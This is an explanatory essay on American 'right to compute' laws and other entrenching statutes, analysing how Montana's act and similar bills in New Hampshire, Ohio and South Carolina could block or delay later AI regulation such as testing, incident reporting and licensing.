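# Laws that bar future AI regulation, and what they cost in lost options

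## How a law can block later regulation

A legislature considering artificial intelligence (AI) can do one of three things. It can pass nothing and leave AI to existing general law. It can regulate AI, for instance by requiring companies to test a system before they sell it. Or it can pass a law that forbids or hampers later regulation, whether by a future legislature, a state agency, a city council or, when the legislature is Congress, the states.

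American lawmakers have recently begun trying laws that make later regulation harder. A right-to-compute law protects owning and using computing resources and requires government to justify restrictions. Montana's Right to Compute Act took effect in April 2025, and MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) describes it as the first such act in any state. The Ohio Legislature's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* has the stated purpose "to limit further regulation of certain computational systems". Three New Hampshire Republicans proposed adding a similar right to their state's constitution, but the House rejected it by voice vote on 7 January 2026, according to LegiScan's *NH CACR6* (2025).

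The sponsors are reacting to many proposals. State legislators had introduced more than 1,500 AI bills by March 2026, compared with 635 in 2023, according to figures from the bill-tracking firm MultiState cited in *Minnesota considers banning free-speech rights for artificial intelligence agents* (Bomboy, 2026). Montana lawmakers wrote in the preamble to the *Right to Compute Act* (2025) that governments "increasingly propose far-reaching restrictions" on private computing.

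### What silence already allows

A permission is something the law currently allows, whether a statute spells it out or no statute mentions it. In a state with no AI statute, a student may train a language model on a gaming computer at home because nothing forbids it. The student needs no special right to do this, but general law still applies, so using the model to commit fraud is still illegal.

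A statute declaring that people may use AI therefore doesn't let the student do anything new, but it can make the existing permission harder to withdraw. Developers may be free to do the same things in a state with no law about AI as in a state with a right-to-compute law. If someone in government later wants to stop them, the first state can do so once a majority passes a bill and the governor signs it. In the second state, the same bill faces a further obstacle, either in court or in the procedure for changing the law. An entrenching law creates such an obstacle, making a present permission harder to withdraw than an ordinary law would be to change. New Hampshire's failed amendment would have been an entrenching law, since later legislators could not have removed it by passing an ordinary bill.

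Legal scholars often use "entrenchment" more narrowly. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) describes an entrenching statute as one that combines an ordinary law, such as "no bicycles in the park", with a rule about how a later legislature may repeal it, such as only by a two-thirds majority in both houses. American constitutional doctrine generally rejects such statutes, on the principle that one legislature may not bind its successors. When Ohio "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat, the Supreme Court held the entrenchment invalid. Posner and Vermeule think the principle has no good justification and want courts to drop it. As long as it stands, though, a legislature cannot simply declare a permission about AI to be permanent. It has to work through the constitution, its authority over a lower government, or the tests that courts apply to later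 restrictions.

A federal statute that overrides state AI laws would fall outside Posner and Vermeule's definition, because the next Congress could repeal it by a simple majority. But a state legislator who wants to regulate AI could not repeal it. *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) uses a looser definition, under which entrenchment makes political change more difficult than it would otherwise be. This definition covers the state legislator's case and fits the AI laws better. Under it, a law can entrench a permission against a city or a state even if Congress remains free to repeal that law.

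### Preemption, moratoria and sunset clauses

Preemption occurs when a higher government's law displaces a lower government's law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) distinguishes express preemption, where Congress writes the displacement into a statute, from implied preemption, where the intent to displace is implicit in the statute's structure and purpose. States can also preempt their cities' laws. In 2025, Arizona enacted a law that bars local governments from restricting an individual's use of computing power at home, as MultiState reported.

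Many preemptive laws still allow stricter regulation. ChangeLab Solutions, a nonprofit that works on health law, gives the example of the federal Clean Water Act, under which states may not fall below the federal pollution standard but may adopt a stricter one. Lawyers call this kind of standard a floor. A ceiling bars states from adopting stricter rules, so only a ceiling would entrench what AI developers are allowed to do.

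In this debate, a moratorium means a ban on regulating AI for a stated period, not a pause in building it. One example is a draft bill covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, put it forward in June 2026. For three years, it would stop states from writing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", a phrase quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The draft would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

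A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A Duke University guide to preemption clauses (2022) gives a section of the federal Securities Act as an example. Most statutes neither expire nor are entrenched against repeal, so they last until a majority repeals them. Posner and Vermeule regard this as a default compromise between stability and flexibility. A sunset clause adds flexibility, while entrenchment adds stability. A law can combine the two. For example, states could not bypass a three-year moratorium while it ran, but it would lapse without a vote.

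### The two court tests

Some entrenching laws let later lawmakers pass a restriction, but they change how courts review it if someone challenges it. Courts usually start with rational basis review, upholding a law if it is reasonably related to a legitimate aim. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court called this the minimum standard for all legislation; a law passes if any reasonably conceivable set of facts could provide a rational basis for it.

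The standard example is an Oklahoma statute that allowed only licensed optometrists and ophthalmologists to replace broken lenses. The Institute for Justice's *Williamson v. Lee Optical (1955)* recounts that the Supreme Court upheld the statute even though it conceded that an ordinary optician could easily do the work in many cases. The justices wrote that people seeking protection against bad laws of this sort "must resort to the polls, not to the courts", in a passage reprinted in Open Casebook's *Williamson v. Lee Optical*.

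Strict scrutiny is far harder to pass, because the government must prove that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Congress failed this test with the Child Online Protection Act of 1998, which made it a crime to post commercial material harmful to minors on the internet. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Strict Scrutiny* explains that the Supreme Court accepted the protection of minors as a compelling interest but found in 2004 that filtering software would restrict speech less. A district court had suspended the act soon after it passed. By the time the case reached the justices, the factual record was more than five years old, and they remarked that it no longer reflected the technology.

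Laws do sometimes survive. In 2015 the Supreme Court upheld a Florida rule that barred judicial candidates from soliciting money, though Chief Justice Roberts called it a "rare case".

The *Paxton* case shows that the choice of test can determine whether a law survives. The Texas statute at issue requires pornographic websites to verify that their visitors are adults. The trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked it, partly because Texas could have encouraged parents to install filters instead. The federal appeals court applied rational basis review and found that the statute passed. The U.S. Supreme Court then upheld it under an intermediate test, which requires a law to advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

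A legislature can protect a permitted activity without barring future bills that would restrict it. It can require those restrictions to pass a stricter legal test than they otherwise would, which makes most of them hard to defend. The Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) does this for computing by requiring restrictions to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

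### What it is worth to decide later

Option value is the value of being able to decide later, when more is known. Suppose a woman has to book a $40 train ticket on Monday to visit a friend on Saturday. There is a 50% chance that the friend will have to work on Saturday, and she won't find out until Thursday, but the woman wants the visit enough to book anyway. The railway offers, for a separate fee, the right to cancel on Friday for a full refund. That right would save her $40 half the time, so it is worth $20 to her on average, and she should pay any fee below that.

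If the friend has only a one in ten chance of having to work, the right to cancel is worth $4. It is worth nothing if the traveller would take the train anyway to see an exhibition in the same town, because news from the friend couldn't change the traveller's plans. It is also worth nothing if the friend hears about her shift on Saturday morning, after the refund deadline.

A legislature with its ordinary powers is like a traveller with a ticket that can be cancelled. It can allow some use of AI now and restrict it later if the evidence turns out badly. An entrenching law gives up part of that freedom. As in the traveller's case, legislators lose nothing by locking in a permission they would keep whatever researchers found. But if a plausible finding would change their minds, the loss grows with the chance of that finding and with the amount of harm a timely restriction would have prevented.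 People do buy tickets they cannot cancel, because those tickets are cheaper. Supporters of a lock have to point to some comparable benefit, such as investment that developers would otherwise hold back.

Most entrenching laws delay new restrictions, and few rule them out permanently. The reversal delay is the extra time an entrenching law adds between evidence of harm and a valid restriction. For example, if a state without such a law would need one year to get from the evidence to an enforceable rule, and a state with a constitutional right to compute would need four, the reversal delay is three years.

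### Laws that are hard to change and harms that last

The word "irreversible" means different things for laws and harms. A law is irreversible, or nearly so, when lawmakers cannot easily change it. This is a matter of degree, measurable in the votes and years a change would take. An irreversible loss is a harm that no later change of law can undo.

Entrenched laws and irreversible harm can occur separately. If a constitutional amendment protected data centres from limits on noise at night, and opponents needed ten years to repeal it, the neighbours would endure the noise for ten years, but then it would stop. If a company in a state with no entrenching law published the weights of a dangerous model (the numbers that make up the trained system) for anyone to download, the legislature could outlaw the publication within a week, but copies would stay on private machines around the world. A death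 is even more final, because no statute can undo it. Bomboy mentions a lawsuit, later settled, which alleged that a Character.AI chatbot took an active role in a Florida teenager's suicide.

An entrenching law does the most damage when legislators have the evidence and the votes to change it but must wait to do so while losses that will outlast the law mount. If the harm stops once the law changes, a long delay may do fairly little damage. The delay adds no damage if the harm is complete before anyone has evidence of it, since a legislature free to regulate would also have acted too late.

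### Restrictions can be hard to repeal too

Even without a lock on permissions, a legislature is unlikely to restrict AI when the evidence is bad and lift the restriction when the evidence improves. Vermeule, in *Adrian Vermeule Reviews "A Republic of Statutes"*, points out that Congress could legally repeal even the Voting Rights Act by the same procedure and majorities it needed to enact it, but the legal power to repeal a law is a poor guide to whether repeal is possible in practice. Levinson and Sachs give the example of Social Security, the American public pension programme, which has no legal protection from repeal but created its own defenders, as President Franklin Roosevelt intended. They also imagine a coalition that wants its climate rules to outlast its time in power. It might set up tradeable emissions permits to give interest groups a stake in the scheme, or hand authority to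 a sympathetic agency. An AI licensing system could gain support in the same way if firms that already held licences came to value the barrier against newcomers.

Lawmakers can also entrench the power to restrict AI. In March 2026, a bipartisan group in Minnesota proposed asking voters whether the state constitution should say that AI has no right to free speech. The amendment would have removed one ground for challenging later restrictions, though it would not have restricted anything itself. Bomboy reports that critics feared it would also apply to people who use AI to create their own speech.

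Restrictions can also cause irreversible losses, such as when a rule keeps a useful diagnostic system out of hospitals and patients die who would otherwise have lived. A permission may also become difficult to withdraw even without an entrenching law. Access to a new technology often begins as a privilege and becomes a right once people cannot take part in society without it. *Access to Generative AI* (Chen, 2026) examines whether this is happening with generative AI. Since permissions and restrictions are already somewhat difficult to change, the drawback of an entrenching law is the difficulty it adds.

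Judging a particular law requires knowing what it blocks and whom it binds, first in the states and then in Congress. Court decisions, past repeals and the timing of evidence about AI harm can then be used to estimate how long reversing the law would take and what could go wrong in the meantime. The delay and risks have to be weighed against the benefits of blocking later regulation, and this comparison can inform how to draft a permission that a later legislature can withdraw.

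## Reading the text: which AI rules a right to compute would block

The central sentence of Montana's Right to Compute Act, section 2-10-204 of the Montana Code Annotated, applies a form of strict scrutiny when government limits people's freedom to "privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes". The act doesn't name any AI rule that it forbids. It blocks a rule if the rule limits that freedom and the government can't prove that the rule meets the act's standard. No court has yet interpreted the act, so any account of what it blocks is an interpretation of its wording.

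### What counts as computing, and as a restriction

Montana's act protects far more than AI. It defines computational resources as "any tools, technologies, systems, or infrastructure" that facilitate computation or the storage, transmission or use of data, whether digital or analogue. That includes a laptop and a warehouse of AI chips and, read literally, a slide rule and a filing cabinet. The definition lists algorithms, machine learning, platforms and services, so it covers AI models and chatbots as well as the machines they run on. Keith Ammon, a Republican who sponsored a similar bill in New Hampshire, said in an email quoted by Business NH Magazine that the bill would protect any combination of logic gates, the building blocks of computers, unless the government could demonstrate a compelling interest in stopping it.

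"Government actions" is almost as broad. It covers any "law, ordinance, regulation, rule, policy, condition, test, permit, or administrative practice" of the state, a county, a city or any of their departments. "Test" and "permit" matter most for AI, because mandatory testing and licensing are two of the main ways a government might try to control dangerous models. The bill the Montana Legislature first considered also listed "fee", but the enacted text does not. A court could infer that legislators meant to exclude fees, though a steep enough fee might still count as a "condition".

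Some of the act's wording narrows the right. The word "privately" seems to leave the state free to limit its own agencies' use of AI. The act also covers a government action only if it restricts the "common or intended use" of a resource by its owner or the owner's invitees. Someone who tricks a shop's customer-service chatbot into writing malicious software is arguably not putting it to a common or intended use, so a rule against this may fall outside the act.

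The central sentence contains a more serious ambiguity. After mentioning restrictions on computing, it adds "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". Those words may describe every restriction on computing, in which case every restriction has to pass the test. Or they may set a condition, so that a challenger must first show that the rule infringes property or expression. A duty to report accidents, for example, might infringe neither. The act's findings support the broad reading, because they apply the same test to "any restrictions" on private computing without that condition.

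### Two readings of "lawful purposes"

The act protects computing only for lawful purposes, which looks circular. Suppose the legislature makes it a crime to train a large model without a licence. If "lawful" means permitted by every law in force, including the new one, an unlicensed developer no longer has a lawful purpose and the act offers no protection. On that reading, the right would block nothing, because any ban would take the banned activity outside it.

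Courts generally avoid reading a statute in a way that leaves it with no effect, and the act's list of compelling interests gives them a reason to avoid such a reading here. The list includes addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public. If a new ban on deceptive computing automatically made that computing unlawful and unprotected, the state would never need an interest to justify the ban, and legislators would have had no reason to list that one.

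Alternatively, a court could ask whether the purpose was lawful apart from the rule under challenge. On this reading, the act protects whatever was legal the day before the rule took effect. In a state with few AI statutes, that is nearly everything developers do. The government would need a compelling reason to restrict conduct that had been legal only because no law addressed it.

This second reading leaves room for laws about general conduct. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* argues that the test makes government "address underlying illegal conduct, not regulation of the technological tool itself". ALEC Action is the advocacy affiliate of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative organisation that writes model bills for state legislators. Montana could outlaw posing as a doctor to sell medicines, by whatever means.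 Someone who used a chatbot to do it would have an unlawful purpose and no defence under the act. A statute that banned only chatbots from posing as doctors would have to pass the test. Legislators could often avoid the act by leaving computers out of their bills, but that wouldn't work for rules on how companies train, test and release models, because such rules have no equivalent outside computing.

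### What the government has to prove

The act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. In ordinary strict scrutiny, less restrictive means usually come up when judges ask whether a rule is narrowly tailored, and Montana has put them into the definition of the interest as well. Either way, a challenger can win by pointing to a milder rule that would work as well. The act gives four examples of compelling interests:

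- ensuring that a critical infrastructure facility controlled by AI develops a risk management policy
- addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from anyone who knowingly distributes deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content
- preventing or stopping common law nuisances from data centre buildings and equipment, which would include loud noise

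The words "includes but is not limited to" introduce the list, so other interests can qualify. For a listed interest, such as stopping fraud, the government doesn't have to argue that the interest is important enough, but it still has to show that its particular rule is necessary and narrow. If the interest is unlisted, the government must first persuade a judge that it is comparably important.

None of the four examples mentions AI that helps someone build a weapon or attack a computer network. Preventing mass deaths would almost certainly qualify anyway, and the state's lawyers could cite the act's preamble, which acknowledges industry leaders' concern that some uses of powerful computing "may pose a high risk to public health and safety". Rules meant to protect jobs or hold down electricity bills would be harder to defend. The deepfake example covers only people who knowingly distribute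 such material. Montana would need a further argument to regulate the company that makes the image generator.

One amendment made the act less restrictive for future regulators. The first draft limited compelling interests to those "in public health or safety". The enacted text omits that phrase, so the state can also cite interests such as privacy or fair elections.

The requirement that a restriction be "demonstrably necessary" is better read as making the government prove that a risk exists, without having to wait for an injury. A strict judge might still demand proof that people have already suffered. ALEC Action says the test keeps government focused on "tangible, evidence-based threats", which is a demanding standard, but a threat is a harm that hasn't happened yet. The act's examples also include prevention. A risk management policy deals with accidents before they occur, and the government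 may "prevent or abate" a nuisance. The act doesn't specify how likely the harm has to be, or whether expert forecasts count as proof.

### How a shutdown requirement became a risk policy

As introduced, the bill would have required anyone running critical infrastructure with AI to be able to switch off the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. Operators would also have had to review and test a fallback plan every year. In the second version, the Montana Legislature removed these duties and instead required operators to "develop a risk management policy after deploying the system". The title printed at the end of the enacted bill still runs the old and new phrases together as "requiring shutdown capabilities a risk management policy".

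Some descriptions of the law are out of date. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) gives the bill a short title that refers to "requiring shutdowns". The Mackinac Center (2026), a Michigan think tank that favours such laws, says that Montana requires a shutdown mechanism and an annual risk review, and quotes the deleted "public health or safety" wording as if it were in force.

The surviving duty, to write a policy for AI in critical infrastructure, is narrow. MultiState counts 22 categories of critical infrastructure facility in the Montana definition, including power plants and water systems. The duty applies only if a facility's AI makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", which the act does not define. The act exempts cybersecurity software, systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, and chatbots whose terms of use forbid unlawful content. Operators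 may write the policy after turning the system on, and the act sets no deadline. They don't have to file the policy with anyone, and there is no penalty for failing to write one. A plan prepared under federal requirements satisfies the duty.

The change also affects what Montana can require later. The first draft listed the ability to shut down AI at critical facilities as a compelling interest, but the enacted list mentions only having a policy. If the state tried to require an off switch at a water plant, the operator could point out that legislators had considered that requirement and removed it. The state could answer that the list is not exhaustive and that keeping drinking water safe is an interest of the highest order. The state would probably win that argument, but the original bill would have made it unnecessary.

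The act obstructs only state and local rules. It provides that nothing in it may "preempt federal laws", but this clause changes little because a state statute could not override federal law anyway. If Congress required testing or licences for large models, the requirement would apply in Montana without having to pass the state's test.

### The model act and the bills in other states

ALEC's model *Right to Compute Act* repeats Montana's test and list of interests almost word for word, with blanks for the state's name and the relevant articles of its constitution. Legislators in New Hampshire and South Carolina introduced very similar bills. New Hampshire's failed constitutional amendment, CACR 6, was worded quite differently.

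| Text | What it protects | What a restriction must satisfy | Listed interests | Duty to write a risk policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana SB 212 | Private ownership and use for lawful purposes | Necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest | Four, open list | Yes | In force since April 2025 |
| ALEC model act | As in Montana | As in Montana | Same four | No | Template for legislators |
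| New Hampshire HB 1124 | As in Montana, with privacy as a further basis | As in Montana | Same four | No | Passed the House; Senate sent it to interim study |
| New Hampshire CACR 6 | Individuals' access to and use of computing | No infringement or unreasonable burden | None | No | House rejected it |
| South Carolina H. 4657 | As in Montana | As in Montana | Same four | Yes | Lapsed in committee |

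The model act still lists "ensuring" that AI-run facilities have a risk policy as a compelling interest, but it leaves out the duty to write one. A state that adopted the act could add that duty later and defend it easily, but the act alone would not require an AI-run power plant to write a policy.

New Hampshire's bill closely resembles the model act but is broader. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Relative to the right to compute* (2026), no government entity may restrict lawful computing "or otherwise infringe" rights to property, free expression or privacy unless it meets the test. The word "otherwise" makes a restriction on computing an infringement in itself, a point that Montana's central sentence leaves ambiguous. Like Montana, New Hampshire defines "government action" in terms of common or intended use, but the bill's operative rule never uses the term "government action".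 The limit would therefore have had no effect, and a rule against unusual uses of a model would also have had to pass the test.

A House committee voted 15 to 0 in favor of HB 1124, and the House passed it on 11 March 2026 without a roll call. The Senate referred it to interim study on 14 May, according to the New Hampshire General Court's docket. The bill did not become law (Citizens Count, *HB 1124 (2026)*, 2026).

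A committee voted 17–0 against CACR 6 before the House killed it in January 2026, according to the New Hampshire General Court's docket. Its text, preserved in the New Hampshire General Court's *CACR6 (2025) Compare Changes* (2025), left out the list of compelling interests and the limit to lawful purposes found in Montana's act. One sentence provided that individuals' right to use computing "shall not be infringed". The next barred "discriminatory rates, restrictions, or limitations that unreasonably burden this right". If a judge gave most weight to the second sentence, the amendment might have allowed any reasonable rule and so restricted regulators less than Montana's act does, but a judge who took the first sentence literally might have struck down rules that would survive in Montana. The state would then have had no list of accepted interests to cite in defense of its rules.

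In the same week that it passed HB 1124, the New Hampshire House voted 185–156 against a bill to create a special electricity rate class for large users such as data centres. If voters had adopted CACR 6, which needed two-thirds of those voting, the reference to rates could have exposed a later law creating such a class to a constitutional challenge.

The South Carolina General Assembly's bill follows Montana's so closely that it repeats its reference to an AI standard called "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a slip for ISO/IEC 42001. The main difference is that South Carolina's bill borrows the federal definition of critical infrastructure. The House sent it to committee on 13 January 2026, and LegiPlex's *South Carolina House Bill H4657* (2026) shows no step after that. Bills that had not passed when the 2026 session ended must start again, as the South Carolina Association of Counties (2026)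 explains, so Montana's is the only one of these texts in force.

### Local governments meet the Montana act

CubCloud AI, a Missoula company, has already sued under the act over a zoning rule. In October 2026 the Missoula City Council adopted an ordinance to stop data centres from expanding within the city. It broadened the definition of a data centre to close what staff called a "loophole" (Weiss, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*). The old rules allowed a data centre that took up less than half of a building. CubCloud complied with them because its computers used about 20 percent of its space (MATR, 2026, *CubCloud AI Challenges Missoula Data Center Zoning Rules*). The new definition depends on how a business uses its equipment, regardless of floor area.

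CubCloud sued on 4 November, arguing that the city has no compelling interest and has not tailored the rule narrowly. Dave Roland of the Goldwater Institute, the Arizona group representing CubCloud, argued in a press release that a blanket restriction that covers CubCloud cannot be narrowly aimed at noise, light or pollution (quoted in Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). This is a good argument if a small computer room causes none of those problems. The city might reply that floor space is a poor measure of noise or power use, but it would need evidence. The city attorney has said Missoula will defend the ordinance.

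A vague right can delay a rule even without a lawsuit, for as long as officials are afraid to test it. After a company proposed a 5,000-acre data centre in Yellowstone County, more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require two-thirds of county voters to approve any data centre. The act left county commissioners unsure whether they could regulate it at all. "We don't know what we have the power to do," their chair, Mark Morse, told Vanderby (2026) for *How Montana’s ‘Right to Compute Act’ stymies data center regulation*.

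In July, by contrast, the commissioners of Missoula County, which governs the area around the city, voted unanimously for a one-year moratorium on data centre proposals (Amestoy, 2026, *Missoula County approves one-year pause in data center development*). In November they accepted a study of the impacts and told staff to draft new zoning rules on environmental and public safety problems (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula County moves forward with data center regulations*). If someone challenges those rules, the county can use the study to show that they are necessary. The pause is harder to defend because the commissioners imposed it before accepting the study.

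### Five hypothetical AI rules under the Montana test

Suppose Montana adopted five rules for companies that develop large AI models or sell access to them. The assessments here are interpretations that a judge could reject, and they leave aside whether a statute passed by one legislature can bind a later one.

The mildest rule would be incident reporting, which would require a company to tell a state office within 15 days if its model contributed to a death or broke into someone else's computer system. The state would first argue that this restricts nothing, because the company can go on running the model. The company could answer that the duty is a "condition" on using its own property. If the judge agreed with the company, the state would have to show that it needs the reports to protect the public and cannot get the information less intrusively, such as through voluntary disclosure. Limiting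 the duty to serious incidents would help the state's case. Evidence of a risk that has not yet materialised would probably suffice, because the purpose of reporting is to find out whether harm is occurring.

A liability rule might make developers pay for serious injuries their models cause, even if they had taken reasonable care. The state could again argue that nobody has lost the right to use a computer. But a developer might withdraw a product to avoid damages, and a judge could treat that as a restriction. The state would then have to show why ordinary negligence law isn't enough. It might argue that an injured person can't prove carelessness without knowing how the company trained and tested the model. The legislature could pass this rule more easily than the others before anyone was hurt, since the developer would owe nothing until someone proved an injury.

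Liability also makes other rules harder to defend, because opponents can offer it as the less restrictive alternative. A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to be careful even without a state inspector. The state can reply that damages cannot undo deaths, and that some disasters would cost more than any developer could pay.

A rule on testing before release would almost certainly fall within the act, which lists a "test" among government actions. Suppose the rule required an outside laboratory to check whether a new model gives substantial help in making biological weapons. Few judges would doubt that preventing an epidemic is a compelling interest. The state would have to prove that new models could plausibly give such help and that the laboratory's tests can detect it. It would also have to explain why testing after release would be too late, for instance because nobody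 can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Results from earlier models could supply this evidence even if no one had ever used AI to make a weapon. A rule requiring tests for "any significant risk" would be much harder to defend, since the state couldn't explain what the tests were necessary to prevent. A state that has never required testing may also have few results to justify it, and would depend on what companies and other governments publish.

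A temporary halt to one dangerous capability restricts people more severely, but the state can draw it more narrowly. If tests show that a model can break into well-defended hospital networks without human help, the state might bar companies from offering that capability for six months, except to security firms that have the network owner's permission. Breaking into a network without permission is already illegal, so the exception covers some of the main users with a lawful purpose. The state would have to prove that the model has the capability and that milder measures, such as checking customers' identities, would not contain it. It would also have to justify the six months, perhaps as the time hospitals need to repair their systems. If the tests were sound, the halt could survive even if no attack had taken place. A forecast that next year's models will have the capability would be a much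 weaker basis.

The rule most likely to fail is one that requires a licence to train a model above a compute threshold, such as 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The act lists a "permit" among government actions, so the rule would have to pass the act's test, and the state would struggle to show that it is properly tailored. Computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so the threshold could cover a huge weather model that endangers nobody and miss a smaller model trained on data about viruses. The state would have to show that models above the threshold are dangerous enough as a group to justify licensing them all, and that reporting and testing could not control the danger. For models larger than any yet trained, its evidence would be extrapolated from smaller ones. A judge who accepted such evidence to justify a short test of a model might not accept it to justify a permanent licensing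 system.

Supporters of these laws object to licensing in principle. The State Policy Network's *right to compute explained* criticises government for turning lawful computing into "a permissioned activity". The network, a group of free-market state think tanks, also counts rules like the Colorado AI Act as infringements. That 2024 law targeted discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as hiring, and it did not license models. On the network's reading, a right to compute would therefore cover ordinary compliance duties as well as licences.

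The order in which a state adopts such rules may affect whether they survive, because it would need incident reports and test results to defend a halt or a licence. A legislature that began with reporting rules could collect this evidence over several years, rather than having to defend a licence with whatever companies had chosen to disclose.

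## Who is bound, and what it takes to undo the law

A right-to-compute statute binds government bodies below the legislature that passed it. Montana's city councils, county commissioners and state agencies must meet the strict test in the Right to Compute Act or persuade a court that it doesn't apply to them. But the Montana Legislature can repeal the act, or exempt a new AI law from it, with the same ordinary majorities it needed to pass the act in 2025.

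### The rule against binding later legislatures

The U.S. Supreme Court explained the rule in the 1879 case about the Ohio county seat at Canfield. In a passage that Levinson and Sachs reprint, the Court wrote that successive legislatures stand on "a footing of perfect equality", so each has as much power to repeal a law as its predecessor had to enact it. The Court thought a legislature must be free to do whatever the circumstances of its own time require. Nearly all scholars accept the rule, but they have never agreed on which part of the U.S. Constitution contains it.

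The rule also settles conflicts between statutes. If two statutes from the same legislature contradict each other and judges cannot reconcile them, the later one prevails. Posner and Vermeule call this the last-in-time rule. A 2029 Montana statute requiring a licence to train large models would therefore prevail over the 2025 act wherever the two could not be reconciled, even if it never mentioned the act.

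When two statutes seem to conflict, judges first look for a reading that reconciles them, so a carelessly drafted law could fail to override an earlier one. Suppose the legislature told a state agency to "protect the public from dangerous AI" without mentioning the Right to Compute Act. A judge could give effect to both statutes by letting the agency write rules and holding each rule to the act's test.

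The Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 applies strict scrutiny to federal rules that substantially burden religious practice. Levinson and Sachs mention it as a possible example of legislative entrenchment. In 2014 the Supreme Court relied on the act to exempt Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops, from a contraceptive-insurance rule that health officials had issued under the Affordable Care Act of 2010. Congress could have added a sentence to the 2010 law exempting it from the 1993 act, but it had not done so.

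Montana legislators could avoid that outcome by opening a new AI law with the words "notwithstanding the Right to Compute Act". They could also amend the act, for instance by adding the testing of dangerous models to its list of compelling interests, or by deleting "test" and "permit" from its definition of government actions. Either approach would require no more votes than any other bill.

### Ohio's bill exempts the legislature by name

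Ohio House Bill 392, the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, is more explicit about whom it binds. Under the bill, no "political subdivision or state agency" could restrict a person's lawful use, development, deployment or possession of computing resources unless the restriction was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The bill's definition of "state agency" states that the term "does not include the general assembly". Fleeson's *H.B. 392 Bill Analysis* (2025), written for the legislature's research service, confirms the exclusion. According to the Ohio Legislature, a House committee reported an amended version on 10 June 2026, before either chamber had voted on it.

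As introduced, the Ohio bill listed "preventing and remediating" public nuisances from data centres as a compelling interest, but the committee removed "preventing". A city could cite the interest once a data centre was already keeping people awake, but would have a harder time citing it to stop one that was still being planned. The committee also added an interest in governing how public employees use AI. Without it, an agency that banned staff from pasting confidential records into a chatbot might have had to defend that rule under strict scrutiny.

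There is a good argument that a law like HB 392 creates no right against the state. A constitutional right to free speech protects people from the legislature, including speakers whom most voters detest. If the General Assembly came to dislike some kind of computing, it could ban it despite HB 392. A right matters most to people doing something unpopular, yet the bill's listed interests include fraud, non-consensual deepfakes and data centre nuisances, which most voters would be happy to see regulated. The bill would mainly move power from cities, counties and agencies to the state legislature. One of its two primary sponsors, Steve Demetriou, has also promoted a bill to limit local zoning against cryptocurrency mining. On this argument, legislators who want a real right to compute should propose a constitutional amendment, and those who want to restrain local government should say so and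 drop the word "right".

Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank that supports the bill, testified to the committee that it "requires a state legislature to carefully weigh" the burdens of new laws and gives innovators a right of redress (*Ohio House Bill 392 would clarify the right to compute*, 2025). The bill's wording doesn't impose that requirement on the legislature, and it provides redress only against agencies and localities.

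A later Montana legislature can override the state's act by passing a statute that clearly contradicts it, because one legislature can't bind the next. This is true even though the act defines a government entity to include "the state" and "any branch" of it, which on a literal reading covers the legislature too. But legislators would have to contradict the act openly, which may be politically awkward.

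The argument is right about later legislatures in both Montana and Ohio, but these statutes can still hinder regulators. A testing regime for AI models would need frequent updating as models improved, and legislatures usually leave such technical details to an agency. In Ohio and Montana, each of the agency's rules would have to pass strict scrutiny unless the legislature had exempted it.

### How a repealable statute can still slow a legislature

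Besides creating a statutory right, Montana's legislators found in section 2 of the act that the property and free-expression clauses of the state constitution "embody the notion of a fundamental right" to own and use technological tools, including computers. New Hampshire's failed HB 1124 contained a similar finding, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *HB1124 (2026) Detail* (2026). If the Montana Supreme Court adopted the legislators' reading of the constitution, the right would bind the legislature, and repealing the act would not remove it.

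Courts don't have to defer to such a finding. A legislature can't change a constitution's meaning by declaring it. If it could, a bare majority could in effect amend Montana's constitution, which requires two-thirds of legislators and a vote of the people. Still, a judge already inclined to protect computing could cite the finding as evidence of how Montanans understand their rights. This seems unlikely, but if it happened, a law that is easy to repeal would become very hard to repeal, even though no one had voted for that change.

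The finding could also help a company that expected to lose in the end. A developer challenging a new licensing law would invoke both the constitution and the act, and a judge might suspend the law during the case, as happened for years with the Child Online Protection Act. The developer might also be able to use the act against agencies, because the legislature placed it in a chapter on agency actions that affect private property and applied the rest of the chapter to it. That chapter has a section headed "Suit to invalidate state agency action", according to Counsel Stack's *Montana Statutes* (2026), and a challenger could argue that the section covers computing.

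Even without a lawsuit, someone has to get the repeal bill passed. It needs a sponsor, a committee hearing and floor time, and it competes with the budget for all of them. Posner and Vermeule, who favour letting legislatures bind their successors, point out that earlier legislatures always have more power in practice because their choices persist through inertia.

Repeal would also need a majority in both chambers. According to the Montana Free Press record, the Senate passed the act 50–0 and the House passed it 61–38. In the House, every Republican who voted supported it, and all but three of the voting Democrats opposed it. If all 38 opponents voted for repeal, they would still need 13 more votes in the House, and 26 in the Senate, where nobody voted against the act. Evidence of serious harm might well change those votes. Until then, the act would survive because legislators supported it,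 and the rule against binding successors would not help a minority repeal it.

### The argument over whether legislatures should bind their successors

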